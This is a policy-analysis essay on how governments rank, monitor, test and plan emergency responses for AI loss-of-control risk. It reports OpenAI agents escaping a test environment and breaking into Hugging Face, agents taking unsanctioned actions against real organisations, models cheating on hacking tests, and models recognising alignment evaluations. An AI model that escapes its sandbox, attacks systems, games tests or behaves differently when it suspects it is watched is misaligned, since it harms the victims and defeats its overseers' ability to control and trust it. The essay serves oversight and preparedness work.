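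This division would help the people who write risk registers, because a bounded loss of control is the kind of event they already handle. They could give it a scenario, an estimated death toll and repair bill, and a responsible department. Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of their scenarios were.

Congress asked for likelihoods in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the homeland security secretary to report within a year, and then every ten years, on risks that could set back civilisation or end it. The report was to include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, and separate estimates for particular threats where these were feasible and credible. The act also required officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal government's emergency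 plans, then test it in an exercise.

RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It is the main published result of the law. The researchers examined AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that AI could make several of the other catastrophes worse, could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might end in people losing power over their own affairs. They expected overall global catastrophic risk to grow over the following decade. They did not settle on a probability for AI. Congress therefore learned that the risk was serious and deeply uncertain, but not how it compared with the risk from supervolcanoes, for which geologists can at least count past eruptions.

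The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon a related task. It required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where the technology is heading, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt, oversee and limit them. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Congress has recognised AGI as something the military must plan for, but the committee focuses on the military's own use of AI and its rivals' progress, so its report might not tell the civilian government how to rank the danger.

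### Canada's ranking

Canada has come closer to scoring a future with advanced AI. *Disruptions on the Horizon*, published in April 2024 by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, rated 35 possible disruptions by likelihood, impact and how soon they might happen. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" was among the ten that scored highest on likelihood and impact together.

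The description is milder than the title, which suggests a loss of control. In it, AI spreads too fast for society to keep up, few people understand where it is used, and competition encourages developers to cut corners. The ratings record the opinions of the people consulted and are not based on a worked-out scenario or an estimated death toll. Even so, the Canadians showed that officials can rank something that has never happened. Ministers can see that the people consulted took AI more seriously than most of the other disruptions, and can ask them why.

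### Can anyone put a probability on it?

One argument for using numbers is that well-informed people already offer them, and many of their estimates are high. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

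If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the chance would be about 5% in five years, the bottom of the likelihood band for a pandemic on the British risk grid. That implies about 3.5 million expected deaths, some 17 times the top of the range for a pandemic. LBC reported that, in the week Hubinger published his estimate, a spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, which runs the risk register, replied by describing the AI Security Institute's work and promising to base policy on evidence. The spokesperson neither disputed the estimate nor offered another.

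The main objection, made by Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024, is that such numbers are personal judgements rather than measurements. Forecasters can get a probability from the record of similar events, as car insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no such record or theory behind it. They argued that the figures therefore look precise but are not, and that governments should not base costly policies on them.

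The 2023 survey gives them some support. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general was 5%, but a different group, asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way of arriving at the first, so it can't be more likely, which suggests the estimates are unreliable. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, noted that some people also dismissed the warnings as marketing before the AI companies sold their shares to the public, although he thought governments had to step in either way.

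The British government does not hold its other risks to such a strict standard. To score a terrorist attack, officials judge the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine these judgements into a percentage. They score large chemical, biological and nuclear attacks this way, although Britain has never suffered one. These scores are not measurements either, but officials use them because they have to compare the risks somehow, and because writing down the reasoning lets other people challenge it.

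The same three questions make sense for AI. The AI Security Institute already tests capability, and auditors could examine vulnerability by checking how closely a company supervises its agents. Intent is harder to assess because nobody can yet reliably tell what goals a model has acquired in training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. It warns that these factors may not be independent, because weak oversight of a powerful system could turn the system itself into the threat. Multiplying them as if they were would then give the wrong answer.

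Officials who describe likelihood in words can still be taken to mean a number. In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute wrote that there was a "realistic possibility" of superintelligent AI within five years. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* reported this as a realistic possibility of losing control of it, which is a different and more alarming claim. On the scale that the register borrows from intelligence analysts, "realistic probability" means 40–50%. The institute very likely meant nothing so definite, but a minister could easily think it did, as with GO-Science's "highly unlikely" in 2023.

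A minister may not need an exact figure. By the arithmetic above, an event that would kill everyone in Britain matches the register's pandemic in expected deaths once its probability over five years reaches somewhere between 0.06% and 0.3%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 10% should therefore both rank it above the pandemic. Only someone confident that the chance is well below one in a thousand has a reason to rank it lower, and people who think the probability can't be measured can't have that confidence.

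The danger of this argument is that, if the stakes are large enough, even an invented story about the end of the world will outrank a flood. Officials therefore need to test whether a scenario is plausible before they multiply its likelihood by its impact. They could ask whether experts can describe the steps that would lead to the disaster, and whether anyone has seen some of those steps happen. The Hugging Face break-in is much stronger evidence than anyone has for most doomsday scenarios, though it is a long way from extinction.

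The register can already show this much doubt. Officials give each score a confidence rating and draw lines out from its dot on the grid to mark the uncertainty. For loss of control, the horizontal line might run across most of the grid, which would at least be accurate. To shorten it, officials would need better evidence about what the newest systems can do and how well their developers supervise them, and the developers hold most of that evidence.

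## What governments can see of AI development

Governments have to ask the companies that built the newest AI systems what those systems can do. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, thinks policymakers need to know how a company intends its models to behave, how closely the models match that intent, what they can do and how the company is preparing for national security dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the documents that define how their models should behave. For the rest, officials depend mostly on what the companies choose to tell them.

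### Why monitoring is hard

In its 2023 paper on frontier AI, GO-Science listed the obstacles as the pace of progress, secrecy about training data, the lack of agreed measures, the difficulty of interpreting what happens inside a model, and a shortage of evaluation tools. If the training data is secret, a tester cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it.

The shortage of tools has eased most. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released its testing software for anyone to use. Measurement is still a problem, as *Updates on AISI's work* shows. One AISI study found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use on a task, and that this also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing. Two careful laboratories can therefore publish different but correct scores for the same model. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in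 all of its tests of hacking ability, so even a high score needs checking by hand.

Governments also have trouble seeing models that companies have not released. A company may use a new model in its own laboratories for months before customers get it, if they ever do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so no customer or independent researcher could have observed their behaviour beforehand.

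The most important trend to monitor may be how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outsiders can barely see it. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the available evidence. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models were improving faster than earlier models had, but the company has an interest in the result. Independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group that could not see Anthropic's internal work, showed no recent acceleration as of August. The Institute for Progress concluded that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure, understand or forecast these changes, and that open letters and companies' private studies are not sufficient evidence.

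### The two testing institutes

Britain and the United States have each set up a public body to examine AI models directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger. In October 2026 the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had over a hundred technical experts. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. By early 2024 it had started testing models before their release. Its work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of companies' safeguards, and whether models can break out of closed test environments.

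AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with companies. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, extended a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and signed one with Microsoft in May 2026. The American centre, CAISI, works the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it will work with both bodies to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards.

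Neither body can oblige a company to hand over a model, delay a release until testing is finished or fix what the testers find. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's role to that of the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, when four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. He pointed out that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament gave the new inspectors the right to enter any working mill and question the children. Britain now has plenty of expertise in AI but no similar right of entry.

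Under the voluntary system, companies have let AISI test models before release and publish unflattering results. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI could have refused to work with AISI after that. A company is most likely to refuse when it has something serious to hide or when a rival is about to release a better model, which is when a government would most want access.

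CAISI publishes less about American models. Its recent public assessments of named models cover the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with AISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI did not need the developers' permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for telling the public about the results. According to NIST, CAISI also writes guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for comment until February 2027.

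NIST says CAISI will also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. CAISI can still monitor AI development honestly while doing this, but foreign governments have some reason to discount what it tells them.

AISI has about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's budget, according to Associated Press figures. An earlier Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put the gap at tenfold and called CAISI's funding precarious, though it credited the centre with rigorous work. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match Britain's spending. Comparing these budgets understates what the American government could do, because the National Security Agency (NSA) also tests models and has far more money. But the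 NSA's work is secret and focuses on hacking.

It is also becoming less clear who runs CAISI. In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also take three senior people from a small centre.

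### The American review of new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is less strict than the 30-day review of new models that press reports often describe.

Under the order, federal agencies first develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for any AI model, and it gives the government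 no power to stop a release if testers find something alarming.

Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said that the order was meant only for models that were a real step up in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for each new version of an existing model. This is a sensible way to save testers' time if someone can identify those models before testing them.

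The review has two large gaps even if every company takes part. It measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but inclined to deceive its overseers. It also takes place in the 30 days before a release, so it would never cover a model that a company kept for its own research. People worried about recursive self-improvement are most concerned about this second case.

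A third gap appeared in August, when officials presented the detailed framework to companies. The order does not mention open-weight models, but the framework exempts them, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

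The exemption has some logic, because several leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to submit them to the NSA before release, and any government can download and test an open model once it is out. But if that test goes badly, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model from its customers. Review before release is therefore most useful for the models that the framework exempts. AISI estimated in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If this lag holds, a skill that the NSA thinks worth reviewing in a closed model will be freely available, without review, about half a year later.

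Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part see it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described smaller laboratories' fear that a handful of large companies were shaping the rules. Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help people train models to pass them or show attackers what to look for. It is less clear why the rules on who may become a trusted partner must also be secret.

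A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) offers a partial remedy. According to the proposal, the NSA helps write the standard and then decides alone which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a model wrongly included or excluded. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would test the models and report each one as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it or undetermined. These centres already do classified work for the Pentagon and do not depend on AI companies for money. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The testing would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, several times CAISI's whole budget.

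OpenAI went further on the day Trump signed the order, calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder pointed out that such a rule would favour large, rich companies like OpenAI and might exclude cheap Chinese models from the American market. This concern justifies drafting the rule carefully, but it is a weak argument against testing.

### When a model suspects a test

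Compulsory access would not solve a growing problem with the tests themselves, which is that it is harder to test what a model will do than what it can do. A test of skill only has to show that the model can, for example, find a flaw in a program, but an alignment test has to predict whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". AISI has begun to run alignment tests on models that are not yet public. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four frontier models, one of them before its release.

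On 2 December 2026 AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people catch misbehaving systems were weakening. In 96% of cases in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Officials can learn from a good alignment test result that a model is able to behave well, but they learn much less about how it behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. A restaurant hygiene inspector has roughly the same problem if the waiters know his face. A spotless kitchen shows that the staff know how to clean it, but it is weaker evidence of how clean the kitchen is on an ordinary day.

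Tests would be undermined if a model could tell them apart from real work and behaved differently as a result. The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The figure would also matter less if the model suspected a test just as often during real work, since its behaviour in tests would then still be typical.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* provides a little evidence on this by comparing how models behaved in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests can probably show that a new model is better behaved than the last one, even when they cannot show how often it will misbehave. However, this is one company's study of its own models, and it concerned ordinary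 warnings. It is weak evidence about a rare and serious act that a model might attempt only when it was confident that nobody was checking.

The most useful thing an official tester could tell ministers is that a model is safe to release, but that assurance is weaker if models behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI can report that it gave a model many chances to misbehave and that the model took none of them, but not that the model would do the same elsewhere. A law that made passing such tests a condition of release would therefore rely on the weakest part of the evidence. Failures are more informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test gives testers good reason to worry.

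More realistic tests would help, but they are also more dangerous, as AISI discovered on 28 July 2026. During a routine test of hacking skills, it gave agents access to the live internet and switched off some of their safeguards to see the most they could do. According to AISI's account, quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in ten of 122 runs with several models. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI staff had not told the agents what they must not do online. Sealed tests are safer but easier to recognise as tests, so official testers have to compromise between safety and realism.

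### Assessors inside the companies

A short test before release can show only so much, and one alternative is to place evaluators inside the company for longer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

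The arrangement at Anthropic quickly proved useful. In November METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's tests and Epoch AI's had given conflicting results on this question in the summer, and it took someone inside the company to get closer to an answer.

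But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and anyone worried about a race should want such details kept from competitors. However, it means that readers, including governments, get METR's conclusion without the evidence for it. Unlike a bank examiner, METR doesn't work for a regulator that sees everything it sees. No law requires Anthropic to show the evidence to an official with a security clearance, though this would be an easy way to inform the state while keeping the details from rivals. The law also doesn't require either company to renew the arrangement. The companies that met Trump around the start of October also signed voluntary commitments to independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence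 Force’*.

Employees already know more than any visiting assessor. Many are willing to speak in general terms: in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. An employee with a specific warning has less protection. CSET cites an earlier open letter in which current and former staff argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. CSET proposes a secure line to a government body such as CAISI, with legal protection and perhaps money for people who use it. This would cost far less than building a testing laboratory.

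### Reporting what went wrong

Tests miss things, so a government also needs to hear about failures in real use. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated government body. Companies have shared a fair amount of information, but duties to report incidents are newer and narrower.

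California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and often called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if either causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

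The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets deadlines for the first report. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

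Governments can still go months without learning of an AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

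California's rules would probably not have made much difference even if they had applied to this breach in full. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Any report would have gone to a California emergency office, which has no duty to tell Canberra. The European code fits the case better, because a serious cybersecurity breach falls under the five-day deadline, but that report would have gone to Brussels. The victim was in neither jurisdiction. Current reporting rules mostly require companies to tell the government that wrote them, while an AI agent can cause trouble anywhere with an internet connection.

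The AI Security Institute handled its own incident differently. It began an investigation within an hour of noticing the unusual activity and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. It published an account a week later, on 4 August, followed by the full technical report that accompanies its *Incident Report*. As a public body watching a single experiment, it had advantages over OpenAI, but the week it took to publish is still a useful comparison with the two to four months that passed before Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

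Shorter deadlines would not close this gap completely, because they run only from when a company discovers what its system has done. A company that monitors its agents badly will report fewer incidents than a careful one, and so look better, without missing a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced in October, is due to review how AI companies report breaches as part of 120 days of work. If it recommends a duty to report, it will also have to decide how thoroughly companies must look for incidents, which AISI's December findings suggest is getting harder to do.

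## Plans and exercises for an AI emergency

When a government learns of a dangerous incident, someone has to decide what to do, often at night and with very little information. An emergency plan sets out in advance who decides and what their options are, and an exercise tests whether the plan works. Governments have long had such plans for floods and epidemics, and more recently for cyberattacks. Researchers have written more than governments have about how to respond to an AI system that its owner can't control.

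### The parts of a plan

Suppose that on a Sunday night an engineer at a cloud computing company sees an AI agent renting more and more servers, and no customer admits to owning it. A plan starts with detection. The engineer must know which public office to call, and someone there must answer and understand her report. The plan then needs a threshold, a condition for declaring an emergency that officials have agreed beforehand. In this case, the threshold might be that the agent is running on more than one company's machines and nobody can stop it. Once the threshold is met, a named lead takes over, which avoids delay while officials argue about whether the problem belongs to the police, the cyber agency or the technology ministry.

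The lead chooses from a list of containment options, which might range from closing the agent's accounts to having the developer switch off the underlying model for everyone. Each option does some harm. If ten thousand businesses use the model, switching it off interrupts their work, and an official who learns this only during the emergency is likely to hesitate. Communication covers what to tell the public, other governments and the companies that the agent might reach next. Recovery means checking that no copies remain, restoring services and deciding when the emergency is over.

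Officials need to rehearse these plans because conditions in an emergency will be bad. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack might bring confusion, failing communications and the loss of digital evidence, according to a November 2026 article in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. A plan that depends on a conference call, for example, would be of little use if the phones were down.

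### What researchers have proposed

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply such planning to AI. It examined what the US federal government could detect and how it could respond, borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. It worked through three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and people get round the safeguards on a public model to develop biological weapons.

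The loss-of-control scenario is mostly about who knows what. By early estimates, a company's new model makes its AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can tell when it is being evaluated and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The company uses it for research anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will do the same. A few employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the idea of an intelligence explosion but prioritise China and people misusing AI.

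In the same scenario, the previous model had already made research two to three times faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate measures something different, but it suggests that a leading company is now not far from the scenario's starting point.

To detect AI emergencies, Wasil and colleagues proposed that officials regularly interview AI companies' staff, along with a hotline whose operators could recognise an emergency and resident inspectors like those in nuclear power stations. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble those inspectors, but no government employs them. To prepare a response, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular drills, a federal unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and written plans with "triggers" for putting them into effect.

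*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk.

Existing definitions of loss of control, many of which Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research have collected, include some that are too broad and some that are too narrow to use as a threshold for declaring an emergency. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer, so officials who used the bill's wording would have an emergency every day. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with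 no clear path to regaining control, so officials who used its definition would declare an emergency only when there was little they could still do.

Stix and colleagues worried that false alarms could make people dismiss the danger as remote and speculative. Somani and colleagues gave a reason to worry more about delay. They thought ordinary defences such as firewalls were essential but might not be enough, and that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. One way to address both concerns is to require different levels of evidence for different responses. A weak suspicion could justify suspending an unknown agent's accounts, which does little harm, but switching off a model that much of the economy uses should require far stronger evidence.

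Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded and strict. These can help officials decide what an emergency plan is for, but not choose a response during an emergency, because responders may not know whether a loss of control is bounded or strict until they have tried to contain it. A deviation does too little damage to need a national plan, and a strict loss of control, for which their example is human extinction, would leave nobody to carry one out. An emergency plan is therefore for managing a bounded loss of control and preventing it from becoming strict.

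Most of the Apollo playbook is about limiting an AI system before anything goes wrong, under three headings of deployment context, affordances and permissions. If a hospital uses an agent to order medicines, the deployment context is the hospital, where mistakes can kill patients. The affordances are the things the agent could use, such as email, the purchasing system and the internet. The permissions are what the hospital authorises it to do with them, perhaps to draft orders but not to pay for them. The hospital should remove any affordance the job doesn't require and keep permissions to the minimum. These limits also help with containment, since responders can quickly work out what a misbehaving agent was able to reach.

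Stix and colleagues think governments will need emergency plans. They expect AI to keep improving and commercial and strategic pressure to give it wider access, until some systems are capable enough and have enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction, which could happen even if researchers learned to give systems the right goals. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption of wider access, because regulators could keep AI agents out of power grids and weapons, though commercial pressure favours wider access.

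None of the three groups put recovery among its main recommendations, which is surprising because recovery may take most of the effort after a bounded incident. For example, somebody would have to certify that a hospital's network was clean before doctors could use it again, and no method exists for proving that a capable agent has left nothing behind.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

*Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, using a scenario called Societal Warfare. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that handles American security crises.

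In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players had to decide how the government should respond. Notetakers recorded their discussions on a standard form so that RAND could compare the games.

Players struggled to identify the culprit and choose a response quickly enough to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures seemed too weak or too slow against such a campaign. State and local officials would probably face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. Players also thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government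 and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

The RAND researchers recommended written playbooks for AI incidents, clear leads for campaigns that cross state lines, faster information sharing, and agreements with AI developers and allies before a crisis. They also treated retraining for displaced workers as a security measure, because they thought people with fewer grievances would be harder to incite.

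Seven two-hour games are a small sample, and RAND paid for them itself, so they tested the players' ideas more than any government's plan. The enemy in the games was a state, whereas in a loss of control it would be software, which officials can't threaten with sanctions. But the problem of finding out who is responsible carries over to AI. Officials in RAND's scenario needed to identify the attacker before they could retaliate, and with a runaway agent they would need to identify the owner, who may be the only one able to switch it off.

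### What governments have written

China's revised National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, mentions AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. The plan covers disasters of every kind, sorts emergencies into four grades and leaves the details to specialised plans. It therefore shows that Chinese leaders regard AI as a possible source of emergencies, but not how they would respond to one.

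The United States has a much more detailed plan for cyberattacks. In July 2016 President Obama issued a directive with six colour-coded levels of severity, as the Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) reported. A high-level federal response begins at level three, orange, for an attack likely to affect public safety, the economy, national security or other American interests. Level five, black, is for an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The directive also makes the FBI the lead agency for pursuing the attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead agency for helping the victims. The government issued a National Cyber Incident Response Plan later that year, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024.

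This plan has a threshold and named leads, and it would cover an AI agent that broke into a power company just as it would cover any hacker. But the American scale measures expected harm. If an agent copied itself onto a thousand idle computers and did nothing further, the incident might well be rated level one, green, which means it is unlikely to have wider effects. Somani and colleagues would see the same moment as the best chance to contain the agent. An AI plan could use the existing agencies and colours, but it would need a second test, such as whether the system is spreading and whether anyone can still turn it off.

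In Britain, an MP asked in February 2026 what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss-of-control scenarios across government. In a written answer, available on Parallel Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He named no plan, lead department or exercise, though if there was a plan he could easily have said in reply that one existed. Britain may still have a classified plan, and ministers can run any crisis from COBR, the government's emergency meetings.

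By October Narayan was more worried, and on the day of his speech at Imperial College he called it "likely, if not inevitable" that an AI breach would get through the UK's cyber defences, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He announced that the digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The work would also cover how to support the people affected, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

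These are the right subjects, but the promise to develop procedures implies that the government doesn't yet have good ones. Giving the work to three bodies leaves open which of them would take charge during an incident. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed a national AI security strategy modelled on the country's Biological Security Strategy, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

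Narayan could cite progress on ordinary defence. The government had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight, though an AI agent can still do a lot in that time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real case for testing the parts of a plan. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reports that the first attempt to leave OpenAI's isolated test environment came around 9 July 2026. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the intrusion there lasted from 11 to 13 July.

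Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion. Its staff revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and tightened the controls on their computing clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They also changed their alarms so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes on any day, including weekends (11 July was a Saturday).

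OpenAI was slower, although the test was its own. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had seen odd behaviour from its models earlier, including cases in which monitoring systems had become disconnected. But OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent system" had attacked it. The two companies first spoke on or around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. A spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

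The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement when it published its disclosure, without knowing who was behind it. So the police learned of the incident from the victim, as did OpenAI, which found out from Hugging Face's blog post what its own system had done.

During the attack, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but not switch them off. OpenAI could have done so but did not know it needed to. On 12 July, even an official with full legal powers would not have known which company to order to act. A short list of telephone numbers for AI developers might have helped more at that stage than a new power. If an agency had asked every leading developer on 13 July to check whether any of its agents had been in Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI might have discovered its agents'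 involvement a week before the two companies spoke.

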